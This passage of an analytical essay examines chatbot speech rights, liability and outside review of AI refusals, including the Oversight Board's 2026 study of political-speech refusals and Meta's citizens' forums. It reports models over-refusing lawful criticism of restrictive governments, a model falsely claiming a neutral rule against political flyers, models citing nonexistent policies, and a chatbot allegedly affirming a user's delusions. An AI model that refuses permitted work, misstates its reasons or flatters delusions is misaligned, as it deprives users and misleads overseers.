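No higher court reviewed the question. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar lawsuits, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia judge had applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's false statement that a radio host was an embezzler, and ruled for OpenAI. The dispute continues in other courts. In October 2026, a widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI from her claims (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't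 Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

People who deny that chatbot output is speech often argue that the system doesn't intend to communicate anything, a view that Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* traces to a 2021 article by AI researchers. Dobson Santiago thinks courts should focus on the reader instead. In 1965, the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had no First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, people could have a right to read what a chatbot writes.

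Whether courts treat AI output as speech has only a limited effect on a voluntary review body, because the First Amendment limits governments, including courts that award damages, but not a company writing its own rules. If courts decide that output isn't speech, legislatures and juries will have more freedom to make AI rules stricter, and if they decide that it is, developers will still be free to refuse whatever they like. While the question is unsettled, a cautious company will plan for losing in court, which also favors stricter rules.

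### A company that writes the answers

Section 230 largely protects Meta from liability for posts its users write. An AI company's own product writes the answers, so Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* expects Section 230 to play a smaller role in AI cases. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and predicts that broad liability would make developers restrict useful advice about things like medical symptoms or household chemicals. Liability would encourage these restrictions because a company will rarely have to pay for a needless refusal.

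FIRE compares chatbots with an encyclopedia of mushrooms whose mistakes left two foragers needing liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of lawsuits would discourage people from writing about anything risky. An outside body that gave similar weight to the information people would lose might push a developer to let its chatbot answer more questions than its lawyers would prefer.

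The contrast between hosts and producers is also becoming less sharp. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, reasoning that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of its content. Plaintiffs are making similar arguments about AI, but its design and content are harder to separate. Dobson Santiago observes that if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages, the defect is what the chatbot writes.

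An AI company also has alternatives to refusing, because its system writes the answers. Meta can label a false post or limit its reach, but it can't rewrite the post. A chatbot can correct a false claim, answer the safe part of a question, or help with a persuasive essay while noting what the evidence shows. Producing the answers is therefore a reason to hold the company to stricter standards of accuracy, but it doesn't require the company to avoid more subjects.

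### Private conversations

Reach is one of the six Rabat factors, and usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer. An insult that nobody else reads can't humiliate its target or stir up a crowd, so the privacy of these conversations is a reason for looser rules on offensive material.

Privacy also means that nobody else is there to object. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a woman's complaint, which makes unproven allegations about her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. According to the complaint, people close to him urged him to see a mental health professional, and when he asked ChatGPT about this, it told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". In a public thread, somebody might have contradicted that. The woman also alleges that he used ChatGPT to write clinical-sounding psychological reports about her and distributed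 them, so the output didn't stay private.

Ordinary people don't seem to think that privacy alone rules out moderation. Most participants in Meta's forum on virtual reality wanted the platform to have access to video even from members-only spaces if bullying kept happening there. Privacy is a good reason to let a chatbot write a crude joke, but a much weaker reason to allow an answer that could harm the user or someone else.

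### Rules made in advance

A content moderator judges a particular post, and sometimes knows what happened after it appeared. An AI developer has to decide in advance how its system will respond to everyone who sends a certain kind of request. The developer can't take back a dangerous answer once someone has read it, which is a reason to be stricter.

A bad default in an AI system affects every nurse, novelist and student who makes the same request. Meta's bank of banned images can also affect many people at once, but only after somebody has posted the image. A default that prevents a whole category of text from being written needs a stronger justification than the removal of one post does.

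Developers can also loosen their defaults quickly. In 2024, the think tank The Future of Free Speech tested six major chatbots with 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, such as transgender athletes and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. When the think tank repeated the test in 2025, the chatbots refused about 25%, leaving fewer restrictions for an outside body to loosen.

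The defaults may also influence what people want from a chatbot. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied how users react to refusals and found that the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in users' ethical judgments of what the chatbot should do, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. If a developer asks its users where the limits should be, its product may therefore have helped shape their answers.

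### Instructions and actions

People sometimes ask AI systems for help doing something dangerous. A social media post can also contain instructions, but a chatbot can adapt them to the user's equipment and explain why the last attempt failed, and an AI agent can carry out some of the steps itself. Even people who want strong protection for AI speech often treat such uses separately. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), which argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated posts and artwork, excludes systems that merely help users perform a task, such as GPS navigation. FIRE also accepts that an agent's actions may raise different issues from a chatbot's answers.

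A simple calculation shows why severe harm can justify a refusal even when nearly everyone who asks is honest. Let *q* be the share of people who would misuse the answer, *u* the amount by which the answer raises their chance of success, and *H* the harm if they succeed. Let *B* be the benefit to each honest user. Refusing is better if:

*q* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious and that the answer raises that user's chance of success by one percentage point. The expected harm then about equals the expected benefit when the possible harm is a million times *B*, the benefit to an honest user. If the possible harm is a thousand times greater still, as it might be with a biological weapon, the expected harm is about a thousand times the benefit.

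People who object to a refusal usually dispute *u*, the amount the answer adds to a malicious user's chances. If the same information is in any library, *u* may be only a tenth as large, and the developer should then answer the question with the smaller possible harm. In the weapons example, the expected harm would still be about a hundred times the benefit. The calculation leaves out honest uses of dangerous knowledge, such as developing vaccines, which could make the benefit, *B*, much larger for a few people. A developer could give verified researchers more access while keeping the default strict for everyone else.

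### The missing complainant

When Meta removes a post, it has a copy of the post and a record of the rule it applied, and the post's author may be angry enough to appeal. A user whose request a chatbot refuses is more likely to rephrase it, try another chatbot or give up than to appeal. Users may not even notice when a chatbot has withheld something. In its later tests of chatbots, The Future of Free Speech found modest evidence of "soft moderation", in which a model responds to a request with arguments against it.

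People harmed by an answer often have much stronger reasons to complain. The woman in the OpenAI lawsuit says she reported her ex-boyfriend to the company as her stalker in November 2025, was promised "appropriate action", and heard nothing more. Parents have sued over the deaths of their children. People have also used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of others without their consent, and those depicted could object even if they didn't use Grok. The British government responded by making it a priority offense to create or share such images, as Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* describes.

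This difference could completely change a review body's caseload. In the hypothetical example below, a platform and a chatbot make the same number of mistakes in each direction and differ only in the share of refused users who complain.

| Mistake | Number | Share that lead to a complaint | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removes a harmless post | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Platform leaves up a harmful post | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
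| Chatbot refuses a harmless request | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Chatbot gives a harmful answer | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

The platform and the chatbot company are both too strict ten times as often as they are too lenient. If the body upholds every complaint, it will restore speech in 91% of its rulings against the platform but call for more restriction in 83% of its rulings against the chatbot.

The result depends on the last 5%, which may be far too high. Someone who wanted instructions for a crime won't complain about receiving them, and victims may never learn that a chatbot was involved. If only one harmful answer in 1,000 led to a complaint, the body would receive one case about a harmful answer and ten about refusals. The lawsuits suggest that the most serious harms become known, so the body would most likely receive a small number of terrible cases and very few about ordinary refusals.

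Account bans may be an exception, because a user who loses an account knows it and has something to get back. Campaigners could also collect refusals and submit them in bulk, as three organizations did with hate speech at Appeals Centre Europe. Even without appeals, developers have a commercial reason to reduce refusals. Users in *Let Them Down Easy!* rated direct refusals far below full compliance. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that when a system doesn't know something, users may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. Customer ratings can therefore push a company to answer too much as well as too little, and an outside body wouldn't normally see those ratings.

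A body could look for mistakes without waiting for complaints. It could examine a random sample of refusals, if the developer removed users' details and shared the sample. It could also write its own test requests, as the Oversight Board did for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The mistakes it found would depend on the topics it tested, such as presidents or poisons. Outside testers also have to identify which responses are refusals, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that open-source tools for detecting refusals perform much worse than proprietary models.

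### Should AI companies copy the Oversight Board?

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Tech Policy Press, July) that AI companies should set up similar institutions. They say oversight needs independent and representative overseers, standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and openness about decisions and the company's responses. They want irrevocable funding, members with fixed terms whom the company can't dismiss without cause, and published reasons for decisions. Each institution would make some binding decisions and some recommendations, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

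They give Anthropic credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. But they object that the trust's governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override the trust. They also complain that Claude's constitution has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognize users' rights.

Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that content moderation differs from AI governance, but they call many of the structural principles "eminently portable". They are Board members, so they have some interest in reaching that conclusion. They are probably right about funding, terms of office and published reasons, because these protect reviewers from the company regardless of what it makes.

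Binding decisions on individual cases carry over less well. When the Board orders Meta to restore a post, the post regains its audience, but an order to answer one refused request would help only the person who asked, who has probably found the answer elsewhere. To have much effect, a ruling would have to change how the system responds to everyone, and at Meta the Board can mostly only recommend such general changes, which the company may reject. An AI body with the same powers would therefore have binding authority mostly over individual cases, where it matters least. Giving it binding authority over the rules would be a much larger concession by the company, and even then retraining might not produce exactly the behavior the body ordered.

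Yoshino and Lemos also don't explain where the cases would come from. They mention cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and autonomous systems that escape democratic control, and they want oversight before a catastrophe happens. An appeals body would act too late for that unless it had access to models before release and the power to investigate without a complaint. Their call for an adaptable remit and a "duty to act" leaves room for this, but they don't say how it would work.

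They also do not claim that such a body would loosen AI rules. Their concern for users' rights suggests fewer needless refusals, but their examples of catastrophe suggest tighter limits.

### Predictions for three kinds of request

The predictions below are for a chatbot that refuses some lawful political requests, sometimes repeats false claims, and already declines to help people make weapons. The experts in the table apply human rights standards like the Oversight Board's.

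| Request | Experts who test the system themselves | Experts who rely on complaints | A survey majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political criticism | Looser | Little change | Looser for plain criticism, stricter for deepfakes and some insults |
| Misinformation | More corrections, few new refusals | Stricter about fraud and false claims about real people | Stricter, unless the survey offers a corrected answer as an option |
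| Severe potential harm | Looser only for widely available information | Stricter | Stricter |

For political criticism, the exact request matters more than the topic. In the 33-country survey, 89% of both Trump and Harris supporters would allow criticism of the government. Even if that figure fell by 30 points for AI-written criticism, a majority would still allow it. But only 21.5% of Americans tolerated AI-generated sensitive content such as deepfakes of politicians. Experts would probably be more willing than the public to allow obvious parody, but about as strict about realistic fakes that could deceive voters just before an election.

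With misinformation, much depends on whether the user wants the truth. A chatbot that corrects a false claim about vaccines gives the user more information, while one that writes 500 fake testimonials helps deceive other people. Experts who look for the least intrusive measure will probably prefer corrections in the first case and refusals in the second. The search engine survey found majorities for both warnings and removal, so the public might accept either. If respondents could choose a corrected answer and most still chose a refusal, the prediction about experts would hold, but the gap between experts and the public would be wider than the removal surveys imply.

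Experts and the public are likely to agree most about severe harm. People in the moderation experiments were more willing to act when the harm was more severe, and the Board also gives severity great weight. Experts and the public would still disagree about borderline requests, such as a question about which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed. An expert body that saw an AI system refuse such questions would probably tell the developer to have it answer them, because the information protects far more people than it endangers. The body would probably be much less willing to let an agent order the products for someone who had said he wanted to hurt his neighbor.

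## What have the Oversight Board and citizens' forums asked of AI systems?

The Oversight Board and Meta's citizens' forums have both moved from social media to AI, so their work partly tests those predictions. The Board tested whether AI models would help people criticize governments and objected to many of their refusals. Participants in Meta's forum mostly wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default and to stay out of romantic relationships.

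### Ten models and ten governments

In July 2026, the Oversight Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study of large language models (LLMs), the systems that power chatbots and AI agents. The Board had handled several cases about governments pressuring social media platforms, and it wanted to know whether AI models are less willing to criticize rulers who punish criticism at home, even when the user lives elsewhere.

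The Board picked five "restrictive" jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It also picked five "permissive" ones that have no such laws or hardly enforce them: Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each place it chose four targets, namely a high office, a named leader, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government in general. It then wrote seven requests:

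- two for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick);
- three for a yes-or-no opinion (whether the target has done a good job, whether there are good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it);
- two for violent material (an argument that violence against the target is justified, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence).

In March 2026, the Board sent every combination to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It sent each request five times because a model can respond differently to the same words. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

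Reviewers labeled 1,090 of these responses by hand, and the Board used their labels to build an automatic classifier for each of the seven requests. When the reviewers checked 390 other responses, they agreed with the classifiers 97% of the time, so labeling mistakes are unlikely to explain a large gap.

The definition of a refusal was broad. It included flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral, and answers that gave both sides of a political question about equal weight without settling on yes or no. OpenAI's October 2026 rules sometimes call for that kind of balanced answer, so a "refusal" to give an opinion may mean the model is working as its developer intended.

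### Which requests did the models refuse?

| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% | 8.63 (2.75 to 27.10) |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% | 0.88 (0.43 to 1.80) |
| Violent material | 94% | 92% | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.64) |

The legal setting made a clear difference only to requests for critical material. (For violent material, the percentages and the odds ratio point in opposite directions, so the Board may have swapped the two percentages. The difference is small either way.)

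The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of requests fulfilled. The odds ratio for critical material, calculated directly from 14% and 34%, is about 3.2, much less than 8.63. The Board's figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between the AI systems, some of which never refused and others often. For a system that refuses 5% of requests about permissive places, an odds ratio of 8.63 implies that it refuses about 31% of requests about restrictive ones.

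The interval is wide, though, and that 31% would be 13% at one end and 59% at the other. The Board had thousands of responses but only ten jurisdictions, and asking about Thailand hundreds of times reveals little about other countries with similar laws.

Taiwan is an exception to this pattern because it strongly protects speech, yet the models refused nearly a quarter of the critical requests about it, compared with about 11% for the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't be the reason. The Board doesn't offer an explanation, but the models may treat anything connected with Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive.

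(The Board's table on Taiwan conflicts with its text for several models. It shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the Taiwan requests, while the text has that model refusing no critical requests at all. The two would agree if six of the table's ten rows had the wrong names. Averages across all ten models don't depend on the names.)

When asked five times for a flyer about each of several named leaders, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one every time for Donald Trump and King Charles. It refused every time for the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince and Xi Jinping. It also refused four of the five requests about Turkey's president, once explaining that it couldn't make such flyers about "any political figure, regardless of country". This was false, since it made them about Trump. A user who saw only that refusal would have thought that Anthropic had a neutral rule against political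 flyers.

The models gave opinions equally often about permissive and restrictive governments, but they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive ones. They were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. The models' reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive governments. That looks more like caution about the user's safety than admiration for the rulers. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception, since all 60 of its answers about Chinese targets favored them.

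### What did the Board ask for?

The Board mainly asked developers to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for such patterns themselves and correcting them, from the choice of training data to the finished product. It also asked them to disclose government requests that affect what their models produce, and to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. It said developers should tell users clearly when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or shaped an answer, and identify the jurisdiction. It also said they should explain their safeguards to the businesses and governments that build products on their models.

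These requests mostly concern procedure, and none sets a target for refusals. A developer could close the gap between 14% and 34% by refusing to criticize anybody. A company that tracked only that gap would then appear to have solved the problem, but the Board would surely object, since it argues that political criticism deserves especially strong protection.

If developers fixed these refusals as the Board intends, their systems would become more permissive in practice. Their written rules might not have to change, because the Board found models citing policies that, as far as it could tell, didn't exist. When a refusal departs from the developer's own rules, fixing it is more like the Board's corrections of Meta's mistakes than its advice on the word "shaheed", which led Meta to change a rule.

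AI developers would find the notices harder to provide than social media companies do. When Meta removes a post at a government's request, it has a record of the request, and since 2024 it has told users about such removals, as the Board had recommended. A model may refuse to mock the Thai king because of something it learned from its training data, even though no official requested the refusal and no employee decided on it. The developer would have nothing to disclose until it had tested for the pattern. Asking the model for its reason wouldn't help, since such explanations are unreliable, as the Board warns.

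The Board reported that models refused more than nine in ten requests for violent material, but it didn't ask them to produce more. It also noted that it has ordered Meta to remove posts that incite violence. This fits its rulings on the Brazilian general and the British riots. The violent limerick is a harder case, because in the Iranian case the Board protected a slogan that literally called for Khamenei's death. A reader of that decision might expect the Board to defend a cartoonish poem about a king slipping on a banana peel thrown by his subjects. The study doesn't separate such jokes from real threats, and the Board doesn't discuss which of these requests a model should refuse.

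### What the study leaves open

The Board couldn't identify the causes. It thinks the more consistent behavior probably comes from the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds, while weaker differences may come from associations in the original data. Deliberate restrictions could also contribute. The remedy depends on the cause, because a developer can delete a rule it wrote but may have to retrain a model to remove unintended behavior.

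Some refusals may also have a more innocent explanation. The Board sent its requests from an internet address in Australia and emphasizes that the material would be legal there, but the requests didn't mention Australia. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in, for example, Thailand. A model could easily respond as if the user were in Bangkok and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. Models were generally more likely to refuse flyers than limericks, which fits this explanation.

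Concern for the user's safety would still be a weak defense for refusing under the Board's three-part test, because a model could take the less intrusive step of making the flyer and adding a warning about the law. Safety also doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, where the protester would face no such law.

The Board tested the models through developer interfaces, with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off and only a generic instruction to be helpful. Consumer chatbots such as the ChatGPT app add their own instructions and safeguards, so they might refuse more or less often. The results also apply only to the versions tested in March 2026, and models change often.

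All the requests in the Board's test were in English. The Associated Press article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* describes separate research by scholars at American universities, who queried chatbots in several languages. They found that governments can influence American-built models through training data in languages other than English. People who write in those languages may therefore face restrictions that the Board's test would not detect.

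### Will developers listen?

The Associated Press emailed several AI companies for their reactions and got no immediate replies. When the study came out, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The Board has no formal way to influence other developers, so OpenAI and Google, unlike Meta, can ignore its recommendations without responding.

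The Board relies mainly on publicity here. Its co-chair, Paolo Carozza, told Engadget that the findings amount to "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders". A company may be embarrassed that its chatbot will mock the king of England but not the king of Thailand, and journalists can easily check for such a gap.

Meta funds the Board, but that doesn't seem to have kept the Board from reporting unfavorable findings about Meta's own model. It found that Llama 4 Maverick fulfilled every critical request about permissive places but refused 30% of those about restrictive ones.

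### Meta asks the public about chatbots

Meta had taken a different approach three years earlier. In June 2023, it announced a forum to find out which principles people wanted new AI tools to follow (Meta, *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, 2023). The forum took place over a weekend that October. The organizers' report, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

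The format was the one Meta had used to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and the agenda had 38 proposals. For some of these proposals, the table shows the share of participants in favor before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66% → 73% | 61% → 66% | 68% → 66% | 63% → 67% |
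| An assistant may respond in ways some people find offensive | 45% → 37% | 33% → 33% | 38% → 41% | 42% → 38% |
| Any chatbot may do so if users are informed | 56% → 50% | 41% → 42% | 48% → 51% | 45% → 51% |
| Chatbots should offer only friendly companionship, not romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |
| Informed users may use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |
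| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if users are informed | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Chatbots may use past conversations without informing users | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Chatbots may use them if users are informed and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |

The restrictive results concern what chatbots talk about. Large majorities wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default and to avoid romance. After the weekend, between 52% and 68% also thought that a chatbot built for a particular task shouldn't answer questions about anything else. Taken literally, that rule would require a bank's chatbot to refuse a harmless request for a recipe.

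Participants were willing to let chatbots remember conversations, respond to emotional cues and seem human as long as users knew about it, but support fell sharply if users didn't. Participants didn't want constant reminders, however. Over the weekend, the share of American participants who thought a chatbot should disclose that it was a bot in every response fell from 34% to 19%, while support for periodic reminders and for a single notice at registration rose.

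How to interpret participants' preference for inoffensive defaults depends on what they understood by "offensive". The proposals mentioned topics "some people might find offensive" without naming any, so one person could have imagined racist jokes and another an argument about religion. Between 69% and 75% of participants also wanted users to control how predictable or unpredictable a chatbot is, so many would presumably accept a cautious default that people can change.

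Some answers were hard to reconcile. After the weekend, 64% of participants in Brazil agreed that people should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law, while 78% wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, so at least 42% must have supported both. Like Prothro and Grigg's voters, these participants backed a general freedom but rejected a particular use of it.

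### Did the discussions change people's minds?

Chang and colleagues compared the shifts in participants' opinions with those in a control group of 1,108 people who didn't deliberate. They made 144 comparisons, covering 36 questions in four countries, and 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. The clearest effects were on opinions about AI systems' use of past conversations. Compared with the control group, participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States turned against secret use and became more supportive of open use with the option to delete.

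Deliberation had little detectable effect on participants' views about offensive content. Of the 16 comparisons on the four proposals about offense, the only significant one was in Brazil, where participants became less willing to let chatbots offend informed users. The forum's caution about offense seems to have come mostly from opinions participants already held. Similarly, participants in the virtual reality forum preferred milder measures both before and after their discussions.

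German support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 26% to 37%, with no such rise in the control group. Opposition stayed at about 50%, and the gain in support matched a fall in the number of people who had no opinion or were in the middle. The discussions seem to have helped undecided people choose a side without persuading many opponents.

These results are from less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and opinion may well have changed since. Roughly 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar. Those who hadn't were generally more cautious and much less willing to accept offensive chatbots. In the United States, support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher among users than non-users. If using chatbots makes people more relaxed about them, a forum held today might favor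 looser rules. But early users may have differed from non-users to begin with, and Americans under 45 were also far more open to chatbot romance than older Americans.

### What did Meta do with the results?

When Meta released the findings in April 2024, Broxmeyer's key takeaways included the majorities for humanlike chatbots and for memory, provided that users are informed. They left out the majorities against romance, even though these were larger in every country than the majorities for humanlike chatbots.

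Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, credits participants with influencing the company's approach to memory and its notices about AI activity. It also reports that the forum helped a team choose a "more neutral user experience" as the default for AI agents. Of the effects Meta claims, this is the closest to the inoffensive default that participants wanted, and the only clearly restrictive one. This account doesn't mention romance either.

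Meta had promised only that the results would inform its decisions, so it broke no commitment by using them selectively. But its account doesn't include the rules from before and after the forum, so the forum's influence is hard to judge. Companies have good commercial reasons to build chatbots that remember their users, and Meta might have done so anyway. Evidence that the forum had stopped Meta from doing something profitable would be more convincing.

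In October 2024, Meta held another forum, this time on AI agents, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants again supported memory with transparency and user controls. They also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardized ones.

That preference could conflict with the Board's position. Saudi Arabia and Turkey are on the Board's list of restrictive jurisdictions, and an agent tailored to Saudi norms might decline to criticize the crown prince. Tailoring might also mean only that the agent gives the correct dates for Ramadan. Meta's summary doesn't specify which kind of tailoring participants wanted or give results for each country.

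After deliberating at the 2023 forum, 61% to 70% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to draw on the views of the user's national organizations unless those views were inconsistent with fundamental human rights. Only 30% to 44% wanted chatbots to use those views regardless of the organizations' human rights records. On this point, ordinary people in four democracies largely agreed with the Board.

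### Would the forum have rejected the Board's flyers?

| | Oversight Board, 2026 | Meta's forum, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Protect free expression under human rights standards | Give Meta the public's views on chatbot design |
| Who chose the questions | The Board | Meta and its partners |
| Baseline | How ten models behaved in March 2026 | No stated rule, only proposals |
| Content | Political criticism, opinions and violence | Offense, romance, humanlike design and memory |
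| Direction | Looser on political criticism | Stricter on offense and romance, looser on memory and humanlike design if users are informed |

The Board looked for suppressed political speech because its cases had raised the subject, and it measured what models refused. The forum's participants considered proposals that Meta and its partners gave them. They had no list of refusals to examine, so they couldn't notice that a chatbot was already declining harmless requests.

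A chatbot that followed the forum's most popular rule on offense could well refuse to write the limericks the Board wanted models to write. Many Thais would find a poem mocking their king offensive, and "inoffensive by default" contains no exception for politics. Participants probably didn't intend this. Most Americans in the 33-country survey would let people criticize the government, and forum participants didn't want national organizations to shape answers in ways that violate human rights.

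The earlier predictions were therefore reasonably accurate where these two bodies tested them. Experts who ran their own tests asked for looser treatment of political criticism but didn't ask to change the refusals of violent material, while members of the public were stricter about offense. But neither body considered the other's main subject. The Board's study didn't cover chatbot romance, and the forum's proposals didn't address whether an assistant should make a protest flyer.

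Meta could test the overlap at its next forum by showing participants the limerick about the Thai king, the model's refusal, and the stated reason for it. Participants could then choose between keeping the refusal, allowing the poem, and allowing it with a warning about Thai law. If most still preferred the refusal, that would be evidence that the public wants stricter rules than the Board does, because both would have judged the same response.
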